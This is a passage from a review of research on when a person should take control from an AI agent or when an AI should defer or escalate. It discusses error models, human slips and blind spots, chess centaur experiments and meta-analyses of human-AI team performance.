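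*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), a companion paper, uses the same mathematics, but $p$ is now the probability that the person steps in. Designers could estimate it from the share of past opportunities in which the person has stepped in. The paper's simulation of bringing a drone to a target height used a known $p$ that changed over time.

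| Rule | Total cost | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Banik and Hovakimyan's policy | 40.5 | 56% |
| Person always in control | 43.2 | 100% |
| Agent always in control | 45.6 | 0% |
| Person takes over when the drone is too far off target | 55.3 | 41% |

The last rule, handing over control when something goes wrong, did worse than either the person or the AI agent alone. It ignores the drawbacks of switching control and the chance that the person won't step in.

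Still, how often someone intervenes is a poor measure of whether she should. A nervous driver who grabs the wheel at every junction would have a high $p$, so the policy would rely on her override more readily. The 2019 method, by contrast, estimates where she would drive badly but assumes that she will take control whenever the rule selects her.

### When the agent's errors come in clusters

The 2019 forests compute $p_a$ from the current state alone, so they give the same value whether the agent has just made five mistakes or none. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) argue that recent errors should count, especially for AI agents that work on long tasks. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the result may mislead it again.

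They describe this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. It has two kinds of error: false claims about the project, and invalid actions. The rate of errors of kind $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \sum_j \sum_{t_k^j < t} \phi_{ij}(t - t_k^j)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the rate without any earlier errors, $t_k^j$ is the time of the $k$th error of kind $j$, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the extra risk that it adds, which fades with time. In Yan and colleagues' simulated project, an agent with no recent errors makes 0.6 per unit of time. Right after an error the rate is about 1.1, and one unit of time later, if nothing else goes wrong, it is back to about 0.7.

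Yan and colleagues studied records of coding agents at work on GitHub to find out whether real errors cluster like this. In one session, the agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, and three minutes later it wrongly reported that some setup code was missing. The researchers fitted one model that used the history of errors and another that used only background information, such as the project and how long the session had lasted. They then tested both on 78 held-out sessions with 52 errors.

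The history model predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 nats (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). Nats measure how much probability a model assigned to the events that happened. For the timing and kind of error together, the gain was 15.3 nats (6.1 to 25.2), which over 52 errors is roughly equivalent to assigning each one a probability a third higher. In a second dataset of 950 runs, in which agents faced conflicting goals and constraints, the history model gained 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

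These gains are encouraging but tentative, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Only 23 of the 52 errors came after another error in the same session. An earlier test on 26 sessions was inconclusive, and the researchers had explored the data before they settled on the larger test. Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task could cause both. This may not matter much for deciding on a takeover, because a run of errors is a warning sign either way. It matters more for their next assumption, that careful checking stops errors from spreading.

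That assumption comes from the second half of the paper, which is entirely synthetic. A simulated project switches between an autonomous agent and a person who works with AI suggestions. Human control has a fixed cost of 3.25 per unit of time, against 1.5 for the agent, but the person can check the work. Full checking removes all the extra risk from earlier errors, though not the background rate of 0.6. The simulated person has no blind spots, makes no slips, and always takes the actions and does the amount of checking that the learned policy selects as best.

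The policy sets the rate of hand-overs, not their exact timing. At the highest rate allowed, a takeover takes a quarter of a time unit on average, in a project that lasts eight units. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is no substitute for an emergency stop. The policy takes as input a running record of errors that fades at several speeds, and it is trained on a score that combines project quality with penalties for work, checking, risk and hand-overs.

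| Policy | Score if the agent starts | Score if the person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with fading error record | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy with error counts only | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

The timing of past errors clearly helped here. Without it, the learned policy did worse than leaving the person in control throughout. But the fading record didn't improve two other learning algorithms that Yan and colleagues tried, so the benefit depends on how the policy learns. The researchers also trained each version only once, and another run might give somewhat different scores.

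They then changed the assumptions and trained new policies. The table gives the share of time under human control.

| Change | Agent starts | Person starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Errors add half as much risk of further errors | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Errors add 1.5 times as much risk | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Fixed cost of human control is 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control is 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
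| Fee for each hand-over doubles | 43.0% | 82.5% |

When a person should take over therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for a real team. A 25% change in the cost of human control is enough to move the person from doing most of the work to doing very little of it. The higher hand-over fee, like $c$ in the cost-based rule, tends to leave control with whoever starts with it.

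Because the simulated person is always reliable, a run of errors by the agent can only strengthen the case for a takeover. With a fallible driver, a takeover could make things worse. If the agent makes several mistakes in heavy traffic full of trucks, Yan and colleagues' policy would become more likely to hand control to a person who drives worst near trucks. To avoid this, the policy would need an estimate of $p_h$ for the same stretch of road, which the 2019 method is meant to provide.

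## How much does the human model change the estimate of when to take over?

Estimating the person's errors is useful only if it changes who drives. An invented example shows how large that change can be. Suppose 10% of the states on a road contain an ambulance, 10% contain a truck and 80% contain neither. The agent always errs near ambulances and nowhere else. The person always errs near trucks and errs at random in 20% of all other states. Every error is equally bad, and switching drivers carries no penalty.

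The agent errs in 10% of states if it drives all the time, and the person errs in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28% if she does. A hand-over rule should err less often than either, but whether it does depends on what the designers assume about the person.

### Four models of the same driver

Modelling the person as perfect means setting their error probability $p_h$ to zero in every state. Any nonzero estimate of the agent's error then triggers a takeover, and because a learned estimate is rarely exactly zero, the person drives in almost every state.

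If the designers know only each side's average accuracy, they compare 10% with 28% in every state, so the agent never gives up control, even next to an ambulance.

Designers who know both blind spots but ignore slips let the person drive near ambulances and the agent drive near trucks. In the other, ordinary states, neither seems to make errors, so they look equally good. If the designers split these states evenly, the person drives in half of them. If they also model her slips, she drives only near ambulances.

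| Model of the person | Person drives | Errors near ambulances | Errors near trucks | Errors elsewhere | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 2% | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| Average accuracy | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Blind spots, no slips | 50% | 2% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Blind spots and slips | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

All figures are shares of all states. No rule can get below 2% here, because the person also makes mistakes near ambulances, and the agent is worse there.

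The gap between 28% and 2% is a weaker argument for modelling the person carefully than it looks, because simpler changes would also close it. The designers could keep the perfect-human model but add a small penalty for each takeover. If the penalty outweighs their slight doubts about the agent elsewhere, the person drives only near ambulances and the error rate is 2%. They also get 2% if they know where the agent fails and use an average error rate only for the person, because they then compare the agent's 100% with the person's 28% near an ambulance. Ignoring the person's slips doesn't raise the error rate either, provided every tie goes to the agent. In this example, most of the benefit comes from knowing where the agent fails.

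The human model matters more when the agent is only somewhat unreliable. Suppose the agent also errs in 30% of truck states. Designers who assume a perfect human and use a small charge would now hand those states to the person. Designers who know where the agent fails but use only the person's average error rate would do the same, because her 28% is lower than the agent's 30%. But she errs near every truck, so handing those states to her gives a total error rate of 12%. Designers who know about her blind spot would leave the truck states to the agent, which lowers the total to 5%.

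### When slips are worth modelling

If the person slips in a share $s$ of the states without trucks, the four error rates in the original example are $0.1 + 0.9s$ for the perfect-human model, $0.1$ for the average-accuracy model, $0.5s$ for the model with only blind spots, and $0.1s$ for the model with both blind spots and slips.

| Slip rate | Perfect | Average accuracy | Blind spots, no slips | Blind spots and slips |
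|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 28% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 46% | 10% | 20% | 4% |

If a careful driver slips 5% of the time, ignoring slips adds only two percentage points to the error rate. At 20%, designers who ignore slips do no better than if they had never used the person, even if they know exactly where both the person and the agent fail. Above 20%, they do worse. Participants in the mock-kitchen experiment made mistakes unrelated to their blind spot in about 17% of their actions. At that rate, ignoring slips would raise the error rate from 1.7% to 8.5%.

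Slips do so much damage here because ordinary states are common. A blind spot for trucks affects 10% of the road, while a habit of splitting ties exposes the person's slips on 40% of it.

### Where the perfect human still appears

Recent work on AI agents often assumes that the person is right. Yan and colleagues, whose simulated supervisor never makes a mistake, ask when to delegate from a "costly but reliable human controller". DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, make the same assumption in a rule for language models that either act on their own prediction or pass the decision to a person. If the model acts, it has a probability $p$ of being right, and an error costs $c_w$. If it escalates, the only cost is the person's labour, $c_\ell$. The model should therefore escalate when

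$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. The person's answer counts as the truth, so her mistakes can't affect the threshold. Suppose instead that she gives a wrong answer with probability $h$, which also costs $c_w$. Escalating then costs $c_\ell + h c_w$, and the threshold becomes

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w} - h$$

With $h = 0.2$, the confidence threshold for acting falls from 75% to 55%. A model with 65% confidence in its answer should therefore act, but the perfect-human rule would make it ask. The problem remains at higher stakes. If an error is 50 times as bad as asking, the two thresholds are 98% and 78%, and the rule still causes needless escalations when the model's confidence is between them.

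The assumption that the human answers correctly suits some of the tasks in *Act or Escalate?* better than others. One task is to predict which of two films a user would rate more highly, and the user is a good authority on that. Another is to predict whether a hotel guest will keep a booking, and a hotel employee asked this could easily guess wrong.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models follow very different thresholds by default. Some act when they are little more than 50% likely to be right, while others mostly escalate even above 90%. They then trained one model to work out the expected costs step by step, and it followed the escalation rule in every test case except a borderline one. Designers can therefore teach such a rule reliably, but a mistake in the rule's human model would directly affect the agent's behaviour.

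The image classifiers in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) first identify features that people can name, then use these to choose a label, and they can defer either step to a human. In tests with experts who always knew the final label, the system deferred essentially every final decision when the penalty for deferring was 0.05 or less, which is the right choice for a perfect expert. It deferred less when the expert was less competent, so the same method can avoid handing over nearly every decision if its training data contain the expert's real mistakes.

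### The 2019 test with random slips

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their 2019 method on a simulated driver who slipped more and more often. They give the results only as graphs, which clearly show that rewards fell as slips became more common, but less under the 2019 method than under the alternatives. The method also left the agent in control more of the time.

It also beat the "optimal hand-off" learner, which had slightly outperformed it when the person never slipped. That learner was trained with a person who made no random errors, then tested with one who did. Its training therefore gave it no preference for the agent in states where the agent and a perfectly steady person would do equally well. The learner resembles the designers in the example who know both blind spots but ignore slips, except that it can also plan ahead. Retraining it with the driver who slipped would presumably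 have restored its lead.

The 2019 method coped even though it wasn't given the person's slip rate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues credit its preference for the agent wherever both sides can act. That preference could come from the labelling rule, which counts unexplained mismatches against the person, or from the hand-over rule, which gives ties to the agent. The labelling rule can't explain much if the clone always predicts the person's most likely action, because most slips then leave no mismatch. Giving ties to the agent would be enough on its own in the example above, where it cuts errors from 10% to 2% without any estimate of the slip rate. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, though giving the optimal learner the same tie-break would have been a simple way to do so.

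Preferring the agent is safe in these tests because the agent is optimal outside its blind spots. Suppose the agent also erred in 30% of the ordinary states, and the person in 20%. If the designers still treated these states as ties and gave them to the agent, errors there would affect 24% of all states, instead of 16% with the person in control. The 2019 rule protects against an unreliable person by giving control to the agent, but it has no similar protection against an unreliable agent.

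### When better labels led to worse decisions

A wrong assumption about the person can also distort the estimate of the agent's errors, because that estimate is based on her demonstrations. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, which extends the 2018 study by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The extension replaced the optimal demonstrator assumed in the earlier study with one who was merely acceptable.

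The test used a variation of the game Catcher in which the player should catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit. Only good fruit falls on the left side of the screen, while both kinds fall on the right. The agent trained only with good fruit and can't tell the two kinds apart, so it tries to catch all of it. Several real situations therefore look identical to the agent, and the study counts what it sees as a blind spot if its action would be unacceptable in any of them.

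Each time the demonstrator passes through a situation, the agent compares her action with its own and records a match or a mismatch. The same view can get many conflicting labels. A mismatch may mean that the fruit is bad, or only that two actions are equally good. Even when the actions match, the agent's action may be unsafe, because the fruit may just have happened to be good that time.

To combine these labels, the researchers used an algorithm from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. For blind spots, the algorithm works as follows:

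1. For each view, use the share of mismatches as a first guess at the probability that it is a blind spot.
2. From these probabilities, estimate how common blind spots are, and how often mismatches occur in blind spots and in safe states.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability for each view.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If a view has $m$ mismatches among $k$ labels, step 3 gives

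$$P(\text{blind spot}) = \frac{\alpha\, q_b^{\,m}(1-q_b)^{k-m}}{\alpha\, q_b^{\,m}(1-q_b)^{k-m} + (1-\alpha)\, q_s^{\,m}(1-q_s)^{k-m}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the estimated share of blind spots, known as the prior, and $q_b$ and $q_s$ are the mismatch rates in blind spots and safe states. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.2$, $q_b = 0.6$ and $q_s = 0.1$. A view with three mismatches in five labels then has a 91% probability of being a blind spot, and one with two mismatches has a 44% probability. A simple majority vote would call the second view safe and leave it at that.

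The researchers then trained a random forest on the results and let the agent ask for help during play. With 50,000 labels and an agent that had learned the simulator perfectly, they found the following:

| Demonstrator | Accuracy of combined labels | AUC of the forest | Reward | Share of steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 47.7% | 0.60 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Acceptable | 92.9% | 0.96 | −9.7 | 15.4% |

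The AUC is the probability that the forest gives a randomly chosen blind spot a higher score than a randomly chosen safe state. Guessing gives 0.5. Replacing the optimal demonstrator improved the detector from little better than guessing to very good, but the agent that relied on the detector did much worse.

The detector improved because the acceptable demonstrator was less predictable. The optimal demonstrator always agreed with the agent on the left side, where only good fruit falls. In safe states on the right side, the two sometimes chose different but equally harmless actions. The algorithm sorts states into two groups, and the easiest division is between states with no mismatches and states with some, so many safe states on the right were grouped with the blind spots. The acceptable demonstrator picked at random from all acceptable actions, which produced harmless mismatches on both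 sides. Real blind spots then stood out because they had many more mismatches than safe states did.

The agent did worse because the algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were. The researchers set the cut-off for asking so that the share of flagged states matched this estimate. Suppose 30% of states are blind spots and the forest ranks them all above the safe ones. If the estimate is only 15%, the agent flags the top 15% and misses half of the blind spots. If the estimate is 50%, the agent flags every blind spot but also asks for unnecessary help in another 20% of states.

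As the number of acceptable demonstrations grew, the algorithm's confidence in its labels rose, but its estimate of the share of blind spots fell, and so did the reward. When the algorithm was given the true share, which nobody would know in practice, acceptable demonstrations led to a much higher reward than optimal ones. The algorithm's ranking was excellent, but its poor estimate of the share had cancelled out the benefit.

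Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose combining optimal and acceptable demonstrations. In their test, the agent spent 33% of its label budget on optimal demonstrations, which it used to estimate the share of blind spots, and 67% on acceptable ones, which it used to find them. This did much better than using acceptable demonstrations alone. The optimal demonstrations give an inaccurate estimate of the share, but they help because they make too many states look dangerous, which offsets the agent's tendency to ask for help too rarely.

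Asking for help too often does little harm in this study. The paper describes a request as returning the optimal action, and the reported reward doesn't include a penalty for asking. Needless requests would do more harm with a helper who slips. If the driver in the earlier example took over in an extra 20% of states where the agent was safe, her slips would add errors in 4% of all states.

Another result from the same study shows how much a perfect helper hides an agent's errors about when to ask for help. In Flappy Bird, an agent that treated every mismatch as its own error asked for help 23% of the time and scored about −186 with a lenient oracle, one that objected only to seriously bad actions. When the oracle then reviewed each mismatch and cleared the harmless ones, the labels became more accurate, but the agent asked only 5% of the time and scored about −373, which was worse than never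 asking. It had learned that the early part of a flight was safe, so it flew on into states that no demonstration covered, where it had not learned to ask. The less accurate labels had protected the agent by making it ask a flawless helper earlier than it needed to.

### An acceptable demonstrator is not an error-prone one

The acceptable demonstrator never made a real error, although the study calls her "suboptimal". Every action she chose passed the oracle's own test of acceptability. She was like a driver who sometimes changes lane and sometimes slows down when either is fine. The results therefore don't show what happens when the human makes real errors.

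Real slips would partly resemble this harmless variety, since they also scatter mismatches across safe states. The mismatch rates given earlier were 10% in safe states and 60% in blind spots. If the demonstrator replaces a fifth of her actions with a random choice among Catcher's three moves, the rates become about 21% and 61%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 40, so the two groups are harder to separate, but enough labels would still separate them.

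A blind spot in the demonstrator would be much more serious. If she can't recognise bad fruit either, her actions match the agent's, and the algorithm marks the state as safe however many labels it collects.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried agents that hadn't finished learning in the simulator. With an optimal demonstrator, such an agent asked for help 51.2% of the time and earned a reward of 53.9, the highest of all. With an acceptable demonstrator it earned 17.7, compared with −9.7 for the well-trained agent. They attribute this improvement to more frequent requests for help, but their own figures show requests falling from 15.4% to 9.0%. A more likely cause is that, as they note, a badly trained agent is worse at running towards fruit, which is an advantage when the fruit is bad.

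### People who change over the day

So far we have assumed that the person's error rate is constant within each kind of state. Mou and colleagues measured the loss in performance when this assumption is wrong. In their image task, they used simulated experts based on three real annotators to compare a fixed human model with versions that let accuracy change over a session of 50 images.

| Annotator | Fixed human model | Separate estimate for each step | Estimate from recent history |
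|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The table gives the accuracy of the human and the AI system together. The gain was largest for annotator 454, whose accuracy dropped sharply after about 30 images. The fixed model kept sending images to this annotator at about the same rate, while the other two models sent fewer. In this case, a better human model removed about a third of the team's errors.

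Mou and colleagues also replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had given. The history-based model gained 3.8 points for annotator 454, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 6.0, and 1.8 points for annotator 1004. The 0.8-point gain for annotator 54 was too small to distinguish from chance. These gains are much smaller than in the driving example, where both the person and the agent fail completely in some states, but they come from real human answers.

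The system needed little feedback about an expert annotator's recent answers. Withholding all of it lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the history-based model had already learned when each annotator usually got worse. Feedback mattered more when an annotator departed from the usual pattern. For a driver with regular habits, a good estimate of how her performance changes over a shift might therefore be nearly as useful as constant monitoring.

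Using a person's average error rate over the day leads to both mistaken takeovers and missed ones. Suppose a driver errs in 10% of ordinary states in the morning and 40% late at night, which averages 25% if she drives equally often at each time. Based on that average, she would take over from an agent with a 30% chance of error at any hour, even at night, when she is more likely to err than the agent. If the agent's chance of error were 20%, she would never take over, even though she would do better in the morning.

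Takeovers can also cause the person's tiredness. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls as her workload builds up. A rule for assigning cases that ignores this may exhaust her on easy cases before a difficult one arrives.

### Too many takeovers or too few

Under the cost-based rule, overestimating the person's reliability or underestimating the agent's leads to more takeovers, and the opposite errors lead to fewer.

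| Modelling mistake | Effect on takeovers |
|---|---|
| Treating the person as perfect | Too many, wherever there is any doubt about the agent |
| Ignoring her slips | Too many, mostly in ordinary states |
| Overestimating her slips | Too few, when warnings about the agent are faint |
| Missing one of her blind spots | Too many, inside that blind spot |
| Mistaking a slip for a blind spot | Too few, in states like the one where she slipped |
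| Counting harmless mismatches against the agent | Too many |
| Counting her sensible reactions as slips | Too few |
| Underestimating how common the agent's blind spots are | Too few |
| Using one average for all her states | Too many in her blind spots, too few elsewhere |

These mistakes matter most when the person's and the agent's error rates are close. Suppose a faint sensor reading gives the agent a 30% chance of error, and the person's true slip rate is 10%, so she should take over. If the designers estimate her slip rate at 40%, as the Generative Error Model did for a program with 10% noise, the agent keeps control and errs three times as often as she would. If the agent is certain to fail, the same overestimate makes no difference.

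Several mistakes can also cancel out, so the overall number of takeovers is a poor check on the human model. In the original example, the best rule gives the person control in the 10% of states with ambulances. A rule that instead gave her control in the 10% with trucks would produce the same number of takeovers, but the error rate would be 20% instead of 2%.

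## Do people and agents have complementary strengths that can be found?

A takeover helps only if the person is sometimes right where the agent is wrong and the hand-over rule can identify those cases before anyone acts. It's easy to find evidence for the first condition and mistake it for evidence of the second.

Suppose the agent errs in 5% of cases and the person in 20%, and her error rate is the same for every kind of case. A rule assigns her a tenth of all cases. If that tenth contains every agent error, the only errors left are her own, which come to 0.10 × 20% = 2% of all cases. If the tenth is chosen at random, her abilities are the same, but the overall error rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 6.5%, which is worse than never using her.

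A rule that places a share $r$ of the agent's errors in that tenth leaves an error rate of $5\%\,(1-r) + 2\%$. This is below 5% only if $r$ is above 40%, so for the person to lower the error rate, the rule has to catch more than four times as many of the agent's errors as random selection would.

### A team of two chess programs

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) studied both claims in chess. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments let people team up with chess programs. These teams, known as centaurs, consistently came first, although the programs of the time were already stronger than any human. Centaur players said it helped to know what their program was good at.

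The simulated centaur was a team of two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia was trained to imitate human moves and plays like a strong amateur. Leela learned only by playing against itself. In each position both programs propose a move, and if the moves differ, a manager chooses between them. The team played 1,000 games against a third program, Stockfish, playing each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

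| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.50 |
| Learned manager | 0.54 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.80 |

The approximate oracle had full access to both players and the opponent. Whenever the players disagreed, it played the game out from each move, with the better of the two players making the remaining moves, and picked the move with the better result. Nobody could do this in a real game. Its score of 0.80 shows how well a team could do with the right choices, but not all of the gain comes from human-like strengths. An oracle can improve results by choosing between any two players who sometimes disagree, so a team of two engines would have been a useful comparison.

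The expert manager was a stronger version of Stockfish that scored both moves and chose the higher-scoring one. Making it search further ahead hardly improved the team's results. At the greatest depth, the expert would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but the team never scored above 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". The expert ranks moves by $Q_{\text{expert}}(s,a)$, the expected result if the expert plays the rest of the game, when it should rank them by $Q_{\text{team}}(s,a)$, the expected result if the team does. For example, the expert would give a high score to a sacrifice that wins after ten precise moves, even though Maia and Leela may miss one of them.

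The 2019 method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues has a version of the same problem. It uses the agent's Q-values to measure how serious a person's errors are, and these values are calculated as if the agent drives from the next step on. If the person drifts towards a truck and the agent could easily steer back, the loss looks small and may fall below the threshold. But if the person keeps the wheel, they may drift again on the next step.

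The learned manager started with no knowledge of chess and saw only the position, not the proposed moves. At each disagreement, the researchers continued the game from both moves, with the current manager making the remaining choices, and trained the next version on the results. The manager therefore learned how good each choice was for this particular team, and it beat the expert.

The system's basis for choosing between Maia and Leela is hard to put into words. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared 15 ordinary features, such as material and the number of possible attacks, between positions where it chose Maia and positions where it chose Leela, and found only small differences. A deep network given only these features still reached 0.47, but a logistic regression trained on them chose the same player every time. So the relative strengths depended on combinations of features. The 2019 method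 could lose such combinations because it removes features one at a time.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and paired it with three stronger versions of Leela, with a stronger opponent each time. The expert and the learned manager both still beat Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle still made considerable gains, and it used Maia's moves sparingly. They conclude that the weaker player can contribute a few very valuable decisions, which are hard to learn because they are so rare.

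No real person played in these games. Each learned manager suited only one pair of players and one opponent, so a new driver might need a new manager.

### The same gap with real people

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 416 human raters, who judged 3,957 items. For example, they decided whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The human answer to each item was the most common one among three raters. The table compares the human answers with those of Sonnet, an AI model.

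| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The model alone was right 65.3% of the time, and an oracle that always picked the right source would score 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to capture some of this gain with rules based mostly on each side's confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pair. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

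The oracle's score also overstates what people know. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets wrong, a coin toss is right half the time. If every item had been yes-or-no, an oracle choosing between the model and a coin would have scored 65.3% + 34.7%/2 ≈ 82.7%. This comparison is rough because the items came in several formats, but an oracle can always use lucky guesses, which a hand-over rule can't do. The same objection applies to the finding that people's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than a second model's did, because random guesses would overlap least of all.

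People complemented the AI less when it assisted them. In one version of the assistance, raters chose from up to three candidate answers that Sonnet had written. Accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues warn that they can't be sure the assistance caused this difference.

### When the person does the choosing

In most experiments with human–AI teams, the person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision, so the person in effect decides when to hand over to the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, which gave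 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually helps people, but the team usually does worse than its better member would alone. The second row of the update is based on only 171 results, because few studies tested the AI by itself. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks that loss to −0.20. The researchers checked only a small sample of the AI agents' work by hand.

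Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, teams did worse than their better member alone when they chose between fixed options (−0.27). They may have done better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but the interval includes zero. The results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams outperformed both members when the person was better (+0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

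In one experiment that used the same design for two tasks, people and the AI together did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on the other. People alone classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, while together they reached 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

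In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. In three studies, the final diagnoses were more accurate than both the doctors' first diagnoses and the AI's. In all three, the doctors were initially more accurate than the AI. The largest gain was in reading spinal X-rays, where doctors initially scored 79%, the AI 78%, and the final diagnoses 88%.

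In the other four studies the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the final diagnoses were less accurate than the AI's. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct its errors. Their counts suggest the problem was instead that doctors mostly kept their own answers. In those four studies, doctors whose first answer was right kept it against wrong AI advice 85% to 91% of the time, but doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to correct AI advice only 16% to 41% of the time. In the X-ray study, the two figures were 90% and 81%.

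These results are therefore better evidence about people as managers than about hand-over rules. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis split the task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether splitting the task helps or hurts. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because those studies may differ in other ways.

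In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) used an image-classification experiment to calculate the best division of work. The AI handles the relatively easy images alone, people handle the hard ones alone, and the two work together on images they classify about equally well. Dividing the work this way requires a way to tell beforehand which images are hard.

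### Teams that beat both members

Some recent teams have succeeded in tasks where each action affects what happens next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. At each step the player picks one burning square to put out. An AI agent scores every option on a scale from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only from

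$$C(s) = \{a : q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} q(s,a') - \varepsilon\}$$

plus an occasional extra option that the system adds at random. Here $\varepsilon$ isn't the blind-spot threshold used earlier. It sets how much freedom the person has. At 0 the agent in effect decides alone, and at 1 the person can do anything.

At the best setting, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people on their own and 2.3% better than the agent alone. The researchers found that setting from the same games, which probably overstates the small gain over the agent. But the design is clever, because nobody has to work out in advance who is right. The agent rules out moves it considers bad, and the person picks among the rest.

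This would be risky if the agent has a blind spot. For example, an agent that ignores ambulances may give "move over" a low score and take it off the list when the driver needs it.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a larger gain in a stock-ordering task. People who received recommendations from a language model, which itself used a standard ordering algorithm, scored 0.534. The better of the person and the language model, each with the algorithm's help, averaged 0.484, so the team scored about 10% higher. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care higher when a physician had revised an AI draft than when either had written alone. This fits the 2024 finding that creation tasks suit teams better.

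### Training an agent around a person's errors

All of these teams used an AI system that already existed. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, instead trained the system to be good where people are bad. Horvitz and Kamar also worked on the 2019 joint-execution method. One version of the training minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\; q(x)\,h + (1-q(x))\,m(x)\big) + c\,q(x)$$

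where $y$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the person's recorded answer and $m(x)$ is the model's prediction. The weight $q(x)$, between 0 and 1, shows how much the system relies on the person, $c$ is the cost of asking, and $\ell$ penalises wrong answers. Where $q(x)$ is close to 1, the model's own mistakes hardly matter, so it can specialise, as in Mozannar and Sontag's example of two groups.

Wilder and colleagues compared this joint training with the usual approach of training the model first and then adding a rule for when to ask a person. In one task, volunteers sorted galaxies into five classes. For systems that estimate the value of asking, joint training cut the total loss, which combines errors with a penalty for asking, by 39% on average with the simplest model and by about 9% with larger ones. In the other task, pathologists under time pressure looked for breast cancer in images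 of lymph nodes. The gains there were smaller, and the largest models improved by about 2% at most. Joint training affects which parts of a task a model learns, and this matters less when the model has the capacity to learn most of them. Joint training helped more when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

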